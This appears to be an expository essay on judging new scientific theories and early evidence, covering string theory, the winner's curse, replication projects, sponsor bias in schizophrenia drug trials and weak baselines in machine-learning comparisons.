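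Scientists at the Lamont laboratory of Columbia University objected that rocks collected near one of these ridges were too old to fit the spreading theory. Harry Hess, who had proposed it, replied that some of the samples must have the wrong label or date. He was right about some of them. One piece of basalt, first dated at about 30 million years, proved on retesting to be 3 million years old. Other samples were genuine, and geologists later had to complicate the theory to accommodate them.

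Both sides may well have agreed that the old rocks were a serious problem. Lichtenstein thinks they differed over whether a new theory had to solve it immediately. James Heirtzler, who worked at Lamont, later recalled that he and his colleagues were "data-oriented" and that spreading seemed to have little bearing on their daily work. This suggests that research priorities mattered. But the Lamont scientists also doubted that the sea floor was spreading, as Lichtenstein accepts, and one man's recollection can't show whether their priorities or their doubts influenced them more.

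The geneticist Barbara McClintock concluded from the colours of maize kernels that genetic material can move about within the chromosomes. Other geneticists neglected her theory more than they opposed it. She said that her method was to "see one kernel that was different, and make that understandable", while most of them were asking other questions, often about bacteria and viruses. They had no rival explanation of her maize, so the theory's slow reception is better evidence of what interested them than of how good the theory was.

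### String theory

Physicists have argued about string theory since the 1980s. According to the theory, matter consists of tiny vibrating strings, and different vibrations appear to us as different particles. The theory needs ten dimensions, and the ones we don't observe are curled up. It attracts physicists because it might describe gravity and the other three basic forces together. But a direct test would need far more energy than any particle accelerator can reach. The theory has around 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, and no one knows which of them describes our universe.

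The physicist Lee Smolin attributes string theory's popularity partly to groupthink and career pressure. The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks instead that string theorists have adopted new ways of assessing a theory when they can't test it. These theorists point out that no one has found an alternative, that string theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain, and that similar theories in particle physics have succeeded.

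Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, argues that both sides confuse support with promise. He quotes another critic, Peter Woit, who is surprised that the lack of predictions hasn't made leading theorists "give up on the theory" and says that they "choose to believe" it must be true. But a physicist can keep working on a theory that she doubts. Cabrera suggests that Dawid's arguments are much better reasons to pursue string theory than to believe it. If string theory is the only known way to unify the forces, physicists have a sensible reason to keep studying it but a poor reason to think it true.

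The diagnosis fits Woit's remark well. It fits Dawid less well because, as Cabrera notes, Dawid told a conference in Munich that he meant his arguments as reasons to believe. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski calculated that the theory was 98.5 percent likely to be true, though Cabrera doubts that he meant the figure to be taken too seriously. Dawid and his critics really disagree about what counts as support, and distinguishing support from promise won't settle that.

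The distinction would not answer Smolin's main complaint either. He grants that string theory is worth pursuing but thinks it gets too much of physicists' attention. His complaint also weakens the argument that string theory has no alternative, because if nearly everyone works on one theory, we should expect its rivals to be few and undeveloped.

### How long to be lenient

Paul Feyerabend thought that leniency towards struggling theories would leave no rules. He dedicated *Against Method* to his friend Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his objection as a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will give up some that would have recovered. If they may continue with them, Lakatos's standards exclude nothing, because supporters of any failing theory can always ask for more time.

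Lakatos replied that he meant his standards for assessing programmes, not for telling anyone what to do. Scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. Feyerabend compared this to a state whose police can call people criminals but never arrest them.

A fixed time limit wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of fifty years would have ended work on Copernicus's theory in 1593, three years before Kepler published his first important book. A limit long enough to protect Copernicus's theory would also protect many worthless ones for a lifetime.

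Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it partly answers the objection. We can be lenient about pursuit and still be strict about acceptance, so supporters who ask for more time can continue their research without their theory getting extra credit. A school or a court that needs the best-supported theory today can ignore how promising the alternatives are. Lakatos's demand for honesty also helps somewhat, since a scientist who admits that her theory is doing badly can't ask others to accept it.

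But someone still has to decide who gets research money. Duerr and Fischer build on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's point that testing a hypothesis takes time, energy and money, and that there are far too many hypotheses to test them all. They suggest comparing the expected gains from each line of research with the resources it would need. A laboratory can then decide when to drop a theory without setting a deadline in advance. It should do so when its next year of work would be better spent on something else, and it can return to the theory if a new instrument or idea improves the prospects.

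Suppose a project on a mature theory costs 1 unit and has a 90 percent chance of producing a result worth 2 units. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. A project on a young theory costs 3 units and has only a 10 percent chance of success, but success would be worth 50 units. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 3 = 2, so it is the better choice even though it will probably fail. If the young project's chance of success were below 7.6 percent, the mature project would be better.

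Duerr and Fischer don't expect anyone to have such exact figures, so they judge the expected gain by the virtues a theory seems likely to develop, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. They weigh this gain mainly against the mental effort required, which is lower if the theory is simple or resembles one that researchers already understand. They would leave the weighing to impartial experts, who may reasonably disagree. It is sometimes easy, as it was before 2012, when physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

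### Does promise depend on past success?

The conclusion in the example above depends on whether the young theory has a 10 percent or a 5 percent chance of success. Estimating that chance seems to require looking at what the theory has already achieved. But if promise is only a weaker kind of support, a young theory loses most of the benefit of being assessed separately.

Cabrera considers a rule that ties a theory's promise to its support, so that a theory is worth pursuing only if its probability is above some modest threshold, say 10 or 20 percent. He objects that scientists often have good reason to work on theories they know to be false. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom was inconsistent, so its probability was zero, but it was still worth developing. Oceanographers can learn from a model in which the sea is infinitely deep. Practical matters count too, since no one should pursue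 a theory whose equations would take ten million years to write down.

These examples show that promise isn't the same as the probability that a theory is true, but we still need evidence of success to judge promise. Physicists who developed Bohr's theory hoped that it would lead to a better one, and they had reason to, because it gave the right wavelengths for the light that hydrogen emits. A theory with equally serious contradictions and no such success would have been much less promising.

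A theory with no successes of its own can still be simple or resemble theories that have worked. Duerr and Fischer count both in its favour, and they want assessors to check their weighting of each virtue against great achievements such as relativity and evolutionary theory. Assessors therefore still rely on past success, but it can be the success of other theories.

Treating elegance as a good sign helps a young theory, but a list of great achievements is a biased sample. Relativity may have looked elegant from the start, but so may many little-remembered theories that came to nothing. To find out whether elegance is a good sign, we would have to count those failures as well. A funding agency could begin by comparing the scores its assessors gave to projects twenty years ago with what the projects produced. It would learn much less about the proposals it turned down, because in most cases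 no one did the work.

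## Weighing early results against well-tested ones

The evidence for a new theory is usually new too. Its supporters may have one or two striking experiments that nobody has repeated, while scientists have tested the established theory dozens of times. Scientists may be right to work on the new theory anyway, but they have to decide how much its evidence is worth now. If they take that evidence at face value, they tend to overrate the theory, because its successes look bigger than they are and nobody has had time to find most of its failures.

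### Why first findings are too large

Suppose a new teaching method raises test scores by 0.20 on some scale. A study of it has a standard error of 0.15, so chance typically moves the estimate about that far from the truth. By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a method with no effect would produce an estimate that extreme only 5 percent of the time. The threshold here is 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.294, so an estimate of exactly 0.20, the true effect, would not be significant.

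If 100 schools each ran this study, about 27 would get a significant result. We can work out the average of those 27 estimates from the bell curve that describes the errors:

0.20 + 0.15 × (0.328 / 0.265) = 0.385

The 0.328 is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold, and the 0.265 is the share of the curve beyond it. The significant estimates average nearly twice the true effect, while the other 73 average about 0.13. All 100 average 0.20, so no school has made a mistake. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggeration to selective attention to the significant results, not to significance tests themselves.

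Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that it gets worse as a study's power (its chance of detecting the effect) falls. With four times as many pupils, the standard error in our example would halve and the significant estimates would average 0.23. A stricter threshold with the original number of pupils would make the exaggeration worse. If we counted only results with less than a 0.5 percent probability under a useless method, they would average 0.49. Van Zwet and Cator also plotted more than a million results from medical papers and found a conspicuous gap where the non-significant ones should be.

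Many real studies have less power than this one. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. It estimated that the median trial had only a 13 percent chance of detecting its treatment's true effect, mainly because many treatments work less well than people hope. A result that only just reached significance typically overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

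An inflated first result can make a real effect look like no effect in a later trial. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives an example in which a first trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of bad outcomes by 35 percent. Researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm this. But the true reduction is 8 percent, which a trial of that size will probably miss, and people conclude that the first finding was false.

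Selective attention also weakens the evidence that the teaching method has any effect. One study has a 26.5 percent chance of a significant result in the method's favour if the method works and a 2.5 percent chance if it does nothing, so the likelihood ratio is about 11. If 20 teams try the method and we hear only that at least one succeeded, the ratio is only 2.5, because at least one success was almost certain if the method works but had a 40 percent chance even if it does nothing.

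### Few tests, few known failures

Suppose a mature theory has failed 2 of 100 tests, while its young rival has passed all 3 of its tests. The young theory has the lower failure rate, but a theory that fails one test in five would pass three in a row about half the time.

We can estimate each theory's failure rate by starting from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and updating on its test results. The expected failure rate is then (failures + 1) / (tests + 2).

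| | Young theory | Mature theory |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 in 3 tests | 2 in 100 tests |
| Expected failure rate | 1/5 = 20% | 3/102 = 2.9% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 10% | 66% | 0.2% |

On these figures, the young theory has only about an 11 percent chance of being the more reliable of the two. It would have to pass 32 tests without a failure to match the other theory.

The uniform prior puts the young theory at a disadvantage because it sets the expected failure rate of any untested theory at one half. If theories in this field usually fail about 1 test in 20, we might start as though we had already seen one failure in 20 tests of each. The expected failure rates are then 4.3 percent for the young theory and 2.5 percent for the mature one, a much smaller difference. The calculation also assumes that the tests were equally hard, but three correct predictions that nobody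 else would have made can be stronger evidence than a hundred that any theory would have got right.

### What became of famous medical findings

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 49 studies of treatments, published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and each cited more than 1,000 times. He looked for later studies of the same questions that were of comparable size or better controlled. Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 studies that had reported that a treatment worked. For another 7, it found that the benefit was at most half as large as reported, briefer, or less widely applicable. It confirmed 20, and the remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged.

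In one of these cases, a trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody almost halved deaths from a type of blood poisoning. A trial more than ten times larger found slightly more deaths among patients who received the antibody, though the difference could have been due to chance. The randomised trials whose results were later contradicted or weakened had a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for the others, as we would expect from the winner's curse. Non-randomised studies did worst, with 5 of 6 contradicted or weakened.

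*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) found suitable later evidence for 24 influential studies, and 20 of them (83 percent) held up. Ioannidis's comparable figure is 59 percent (20 of 34), which excludes the 11 unchallenged findings. Including them lowers it to 44 percent. The standards also differed, because Da Costa's group accepted a smaller effect if it was still significant and the two margins of error overlapped, whereas Ioannidis counted a benefit that had fallen by half as a problem even if it met both conditions.

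Neither difference explains why da Costa and colleagues found almost no inflation, with early effects averaging 1.03 times the later ones. Clinical research may have improved, since researchers now have to register many trials in advance. But the sample was small and highly selected, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.21.

The first report of a link between some factor and a disease often overstates the effect. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compares such reports with later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Among 256 first reports that the meta-analyses confirmed, 59 percent had overstated the effect by more than half. The largest study of each question agreed much better with the pooled result, partly because it contributes most to the pool.

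### Repeating the experiments

Ioannidis had to rely on whatever later studies existed. In a replication project, researchers choose a set of published findings and test them again with new data, usually following a plan they fixed in advance.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), the best-known replication project, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. It used the original materials where possible and invited the original researchers to review the plans. Of the 97 studies that had reported a positive result, 35 produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have done so. The average effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20 on a correlation scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

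Some of the 62 findings that failed to replicate may still be true. The replications had 92 percent power on average, but only to detect effects as large as the published ones. If the true effect is half as large, a study with that much power has less than a 40 percent chance of detecting it. A success rate of 36 percent could therefore come from a mixture of true and false findings, or from a large number of true ones whose effects the original studies had exaggerated.

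The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the expertise of the original or replicating team did. It found little sign that replications failed because the replicators were inexperienced, as some people claim.

The largest replication project so far reported its results in April 2026. It was part of SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields ranging from economics and education to psychology and sociology.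 About 55 percent of the claims replicated, or 49 percent if each paper counts once. The median effect size was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

These figures depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29 to 75 percent. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error. The highest comes from pooling the original result with the new one and requiring the combined result to be significant. That test is easy to pass because every original result was positive.

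López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for any of these methods to give a firm verdict. His reanalysis of the SCORE data combines each pair of results after correcting for likely bias in the original. The combined estimates are much closer to the replications than to the originals, but between 59 and 81 percent of them still indicate some effect. This suggests that exaggeration in the original studies was a bigger problem than outright error.

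The exaggeration has another source besides chance. In another part of SCORE, more than 450 researchers reanalysed the original data from 100 papers. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but the average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49 (on a different scale from the one above). New samples can't explain this drop, because the reanalyses used the original data. The original researchers had apparently tended to choose methods of analysis that gave larger effects.

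### Discounting an early result

The simplest remedy is to compare results from the same stage of testing. Ioannidis's cases include angioplasty, in which doctors reopen a blocked artery with a small balloon. In a first trial of 395 heart-attack patients, it reduced deaths and repeat attacks by 58 percent compared with a clot-dissolving drug. A later meta-analysis put the reduction at 30 percent. Suppose the first trial of a new treatment reports a 45 percent reduction against the same drug. The new treatment has done worse than angioplasty did in its first trial, even though 45 percent is well above the later figure of 30 percent. If the new figure shrinks in the same proportion, it will fall to about 23 percent.

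One treatment's history is a poor guide to another's, though, and angioplasty is still in use partly because its benefit didn't vanish. The history of many treatments, including those that failed, would be a better basis for deciding how much to discount early results.

Statisticians make such a discount by shrinkage, which means pulling each estimate towards zero, or towards the average for its field, and pulling uncertain estimates furthest. In the simplest version, which van Zwet and Cator analyse, true effects in a field follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of τ (the Greek letter tau). The discounted estimate is then:

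estimate × τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Suppose we compare the teaching method, which has an early result of 0.385 (standard error 0.15), with a well-tested method that has an estimated effect of 0.25 (standard error 0.05).

| | Early result | Well-tested result |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 0.385 | 0.25 |
| Discounted, if τ is 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Discounted, if τ is 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

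The well-tested method comes out ahead in a field where most effects are small, but the early result keeps its lead where large effects are common. The verdict changes when τ is about 0.19, so someone has to estimate τ from past results before looking at which method it favours. Van Zwet and colleagues did something similar for medicine, using their 23,747 trials to discount the result of any new trial. They expect some statisticians to object that a particular trial isn't a random draw from all of medicine. If journals kept disappointing trials out of the database, the discount is too small.

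Shrinkage has worked fairly well in practice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) reports a test on 167 business experiments that a company had run twice. Shrinking every first result towards the overall average predicted the second result with 12 percent less error than taking the first result at face value. The 2026 version of the paper explains that this method pulled some genuine successes down too far. A more flexible method reduced the error by 21 percent.

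A formula of this kind corrects for luck but not for a biased trial. Medical researchers therefore also grade the certainty of evidence, most often with a system called GRADE, which an international group began developing in 2000. Assessors rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts as low. Assessors lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates, or if other studies seem to have gone unpublished. They also lower it for indirect evidence, such as results from patients unlike those in question (tests of outdated AI models would have the same weakness). They can raise the rating of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large.

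An assessor using GRADE would have been wary of the antibody for blood poisoning, because 200 patients give an imprecise estimate. GRADE gives non-randomised studies a lower starting rating, and their poor record in Ioannidis's sample gives some support for this, though there were only six of them. The ratings involve judgement, and a word like "moderate" can't be used in a likelihood ratio. But if the same assessors grade both sides by the same rules, readers can see when a large early effect is being compared with a smaller but much more certain one.

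### When a decision can't wait

One objection to this caution is that it favours whatever came first. An established treatment has a long record partly because it is established, and a new one can't build a record if everyone waits for it to have one before trying it. The wait may also never end, since Da Costa's group found no suitable replication for 65 of the 89 influential studies it began with.

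HIV treatment shows how trusting early results too much or too little can do harm. According to Ioannidis's *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006), 25 randomised trials had found that some treatment improved survival before powerful drugs arrived. Several of those benefits no longer look credible, and the reported effects of the treatments that later failed were about as large as those of the treatments doctors went on to use. But a 1997 trial with 1,156 patients correctly found a benefit from a three-drug combination. Doctors who ignored every unreplicated result would have withheld that combination from dying patients.

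Discounting an early result is different from ignoring it. Suppose an established drug saves 20 lives for every 1,000 patients, and the only trial of a new drug suggests it saves 50. If first trials in this field usually report twice the true effect, the best estimate for the new drug is 25, and a hospital that has to choose today should choose it. If they usually report three times the true effect, the estimate is about 17, and the hospital should keep the old drug. The new drug is the better choice as long as first trials usually exaggerate the effect by a factor of less than 2.5.

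The hospital can also estimate the harm from waiting. With 1,000 patients a year and an expected advantage of 5 lives per 1,000, waiting four years for a larger trial would lead to about 20 more deaths. A hospital that can easily switch back has less reason to wait than one that must first spend millions on equipment. Panels using GRADE can take such consequences into account because they rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. They can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence when patients would otherwise probably die. The hospital might also give each drug to half its patients at random, which would let it treat people now and gather better evidence for its next decision.

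## Unequal effort and badly chosen comparators

A hospital choosing between two drugs should also ask who ran the trials. Each trial measures a drug against a comparator, such as a placebo or a rival drug, and the company that pays for the trial usually chooses the comparator and its dose. The company knows its own drug well and has good reason to get the best results from it. If it takes less care with the comparator, even a large trial can favour the wrong drug. Scientists face the same problem when they test their own theory or method against someone else's.

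### Drugs that beat each other in turn

For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs directly with one another. Drug companies helped fund 33 of them. In the abstracts of 30 company-funded reports, the team replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed on all 30 and judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug.

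The drugs therefore beat each other in turn. Olanzapine tended to do better than risperidone when Lilly, which makes olanzapine, paid for the trial, and worse when Janssen, which makes risperidone, paid. Three drugs can't each be better than the next in a circle if "better" means the same thing in every comparison.

We learn little from a sponsor's win when sponsors almost always win. Suppose a sponsor's drug wins 95 percent of its trials if it is the better drug and 85 percent if it is the worse one. The likelihood ratio for a win is then 95 to 85, or about 1.1. A defeat would be more informative, because it is three times as probable if the sponsor's drug is worse, but there were only three defeats among the 30 abstracts.

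### How a comparator can lose

The most obvious way to put a comparator at a disadvantage is to give it at the wrong dose. By the mid-1990s, studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems with no added benefit. Some trials by rival companies still allowed 10 or 12 milligrams, while Janssen, which made risperidone, used 2 to 6 in some of its own. A dose can also be too low. Several trials limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams, although Heres and colleagues consider 20 the most effective dose.

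How fast doctors increase the dose matters too. They have to raise risperidone in steps, but not olanzapine. In a trial lasting only a few weeks, a slow increase leaves risperidone less time to work, and a fast one may cause more side effects.

The choice of patients can bias a trial against an older drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs were first compared with it, so some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success. Suppose two drugs each help 60 percent of new patients, but a third of the patients in a trial have already failed to improve on the older drug, and it now helps only 15 percent of that third. The older drug will help 45 percent of all the patients. If the newer drug still helps 60 percent, it will look much better, although the two are equally good for new patients. Researchers seldom reported whether they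 had excluded patients who had already failed to improve on the older drug.

Some companies set out to show only that their drug was not much worse than the comparator, so the result depends on how much worse the trial allows the drug to be. In two trials, a drug could count as equivalent if it achieved just over 60 percent of the comparator's effect. If the comparator lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a drug that might lower it by only 13 would pass.

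The wording of a report can also favour the sponsor. One abstract detailed a significant advantage in movement problems but mentioned the drug's own side effects without saying whether those differences were significant. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors. A reader who took three such presentations for independent trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply them and get a combined ratio of 27 instead of 3.

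Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Testing this would require repeating the trial without the suspect choice. They thought most of the problems were subtle and didn't accuse the companies of trying to mislead anyone. The two authors who looked for these problems knew who had paid for each trial, so they may have noticed more of them where they expected bias. Companies may also have won so often partly because they preferred to run or publish trials that favoured their drugs.

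Ignoring company trials would be a poor solution. According to Heres and colleagues, company trials often have better methods than independent ones, with careful randomisation and regular data checks. The nine independent trials in their review had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and many trials of that size are too small to detect a modest difference.

### A large independent trial

*Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients* describes the SINO trial, which was large and independent of the drug industry. Doctors at 32 hospitals randomly assigned 3,067 patients to one of seven drugs for six weeks and could adjust the dose. The people who rated symptoms didn't know which drug each patient was taking.

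Olanzapine and risperidone reduced symptoms by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more than quetiapine, aripiprazole and ziprasidone did. They did not do significantly better than two much older drugs, haloperidol and perphenazine. Quetiapine did worse than olanzapine, so the trial supports at most two of the claims in the circle.

The choice of outcome still matters. *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?*, in Psychiatric News, reports that 95 percent of patients on risperidone developed high levels of the hormone prolactin, against 10 percent on aripiprazole. Olanzapine caused the most weight gain. A company could truthfully advertise that aripiprazole beats risperidone or olanzapine by choosing which side effect to compare. All the patients were Han Chinese adults aged 18 to 45 in hospital with acute symptoms, so the ranking might differ in older people or over several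 years.

### Comparing drugs through a third one

No trial can include every drug, so researchers often compare two drugs indirectly, through a comparator that each has been tested against. Suppose drug A lowers a symptom score by 10 points more than a placebo does, and drug B, in different trials, lowers it by 7 points more. The indirect estimate is that A lowers the score by 3 points more than B. This estimate is less certain than either of the figures used to calculate it, because their errors combine. If each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, so B could still be the better drug.

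The calculation assumes that the two sets of trials were alike in everything that affects how far a drug beats the comparator. If the trials of A recruited sicker patients, who had more room to improve, B might have beaten the placebo by 10 points in those patients too. The comparator also has to be the same treatment in both sets, at the same dose. Suppose A beat haloperidol by 5 points in trials that used too high a dose of haloperidol, and B beat a sensible dose by 2 points. The difference in dose could then account for A's whole advantage over B, and the comparison would be unfair to B as well as to haloperidol.

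If trials have also compared A with B directly, we can check whether the direct and indirect estimates agree. They disagree if trials find olanzapine better than risperidone, risperidone better than quetiapine, and quetiapine better than olanzapine, because the first two results give an indirect estimate that favours olanzapine over quetiapine.

*Comparative efficacy and tolerability of antidopaminergic and muscarinic antipsychotics for acute schizophrenia* (2026), a network meta-analysis in *The Lancet*, combines direct and indirect comparisons of 24 drugs from 438 trials. Clozapine, amisulpride, olanzapine and risperidone each reduced symptoms more than at least three other drugs, but the researchers had only low to moderate confidence in these estimates. They also found 5,117 Chinese trials but left most of them out because the investigators didn't reply to questions or reported serious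 problems with their methods.

Pooling trials doesn't remove a bias that many of them share, so the analysis alone can't rule out that sponsors' choices of dose affected the results. But olanzapine and risperidone also did better than several rivals in the independent SINO trial, which is unlikely to have the same faults. The evidence is weaker for xanomeline-trospium, a new type of drug approved in 2024. The *Lancet* researchers want trials comparing it directly with other antipsychotics before they treat its effectiveness as confirmed.

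### The best of thirty tries

Unequal effort is easier to measure in machine learning, where researchers write programs that learn from data and call the comparator a baseline. Before training a program, they must choose its settings, such as how far it adjusts itself at each step. They can rarely work out the best settings in advance, so they try several and keep the best, which is called tuning. Researchers who invent a new method often tune it much more thoroughly than the baseline.

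Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores across different settings follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researchers try 30 settings of their own method and only one of the baseline, their best score will be about 2 points higher than the baseline's on average. Their method will score higher 30 times in 31, because each of the 31 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Even if their method were 1 point worse than the baseline, it would appear about 1 point better on average.

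| Settings tried | Average lead of the best over a typical setting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 30 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 294 | 2.9 points |

The chosen setting may really be 2 points better than a typical one, in which case the comparison is unfair because nobody looked for an equally good setting of the baseline. But some of its lead may be luck on that test, as with the inflated early findings in medicine. If luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, the chosen setting is only about 1 point better, and the other point will disappear on new data. Researchers can avoid reporting the lucky part by choosing the settings on one set of data and measuring the final score on another.

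Scientific theories often have settings too. Suppose Lind builds a computer model of the lake and adjusts the trout's sensitivity to heat until the model fits the records. He then runs a model of Moreau's fertiliser theory once, with figures from a textbook. His own model will probably fit better even if both theories are equally good, because he has compared the best version of one with a typical version of the other.

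### Weak baselines

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that machine-learning researchers usually choose which competitors to include, score those competitors themselves and decide which tests to report. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 articles claiming that machine learning could solve the equations of moving fluids faster than standard methods. In 60 of these, the standard method was a weak baseline.

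McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. First, researchers should compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracies at equal speed. A standard program runs much faster but less accurately if it divides the fluid into fewer, larger cells, so a comparison that ignored accuracy could show a large speedup from changing the cell size alone. Second, researchers should compare against a standard method that is efficient for the problem, since some standard methods are orders of magnitude slower than others.

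The two physicists then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One machine-learning program had been reported as 24 times faster than its original baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one. Another, reported as 1,000 times faster, was still 7 times faster. McGreivy and Hakim improved only the standard methods, and the same effort might have improved the new ones. That leaves open what machine learning could achieve, but it doesn't defend the original claims, which were about the programs as published.

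In a similar study, *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) examined, step by step, one claim about a program that decides where to put material in a structure to make it stiff.

| Comparison with the standard program | Speed advantage |
|---|---|
| Times published for the new program | 134 |
| Both programs run on the same computer | 78.6 |
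| Efficient version of the standard program | 18.6 |
| Standard program stopped once its design is as good | 3.47 |

Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after seeing the results, which gives the standard program its best case. The new program was still faster, so the original comparison had exaggerated a real advantage. Another method they tested in depth was slower than the standard program on all six problems.

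The baseline is sometimes an earlier version of the same system. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, in which a language model receives rewards for some of its answers. Most of these papers reported much lower scores for the original models than other researchers had found. In one, random rewards raised a model's score on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, from a reported starting score of about 49 percent. Other teams had measured the starting score at about 64 percent, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points. Chandak and colleagues suspect that some of the models had mainly learned to format their answers so that the scoring software could read them.

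A reader commenting on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the version on the forum LessWrong, pointed out a weakness in this argument. A better test procedure might have added 15 points to the model's score after training as well as before, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that the model should be tested the same way before and after training, but as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. The critics had therefore also compared scores from two different procedures. They showed that the papers lacked good evidence of a large gain, but they didn't rule one out.

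*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of published models with the same software and hardware. One popular mathematics test has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Scores on small tests like this varied so much between runs of the same model that the paper recommends averaging at least ten runs. Reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to models that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, but it did more for models without that training. These were small models from early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning can do in general.

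### How common the problem is

Two audits from 2026 suggest that weak baselines are widespread. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers about learning from networks, such as molecules or social connections. In 67.1 percent of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for the same method on the same data.

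That percentage sounds worse than it is, because a paper with dozens of results is counted if even one of its scores is low. For individual results, the rate was at most 29.6 percent on any dataset. Ritzert also did not correct for running thousands of statistical tests, and admits that some of the scores may come from incompatible procedures. But many of the gaps were large. In 38.5 percent of cases, using the better published score would have moved the method at least halfway to the best known result.

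The other audit concerns a technique called SMOTE. A program that learns from medical records may see very few examples of a rare disease, and SMOTE creates artificial examples by blending real cases that resemble each other. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 studies that proposed a new method for such problems, often a variant of SMOTE. In 68 of them, the researchers concluded that their own method was best overall. The only exception was also the only study whose researchers had registered their plan in advance.

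Journals tend not to publish methods that fail, so we would expect most published methods to beat their rivals even if every test were fair. But Intharah and colleagues also found unequal effort. In one study, the researchers chose their own method's settings from 294 combinations and SMOTE's from 2. Based on the table above, that difference would give a method that was no better an advantage of about 2.3 points, though the real advantage would be smaller because similar settings give similar scores. Intharah and colleagues also checked 71 studies to see whether the researchers had chosen settings using the same data they used for the final scores, and about half had.

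Intharah's team also suspected that new methods won more often on data their inventors had altered or created, but found no sign of this. The new methods beat SMOTE in 75 percent of comparisons on such data and in 80 percent on original data.

### Fairer tests

The simplest remedy is to put equal effort into tuning both methods, even though their best settings may differ. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures for adjusting a language model during training. One setting, which controls how strongly the procedure shrinks the model's internal numbers, worked best at about 0.6 for a procedure called Lion and at about 0.1 for the standard one, AdamW. Using either value for both would favour the procedure it suits.

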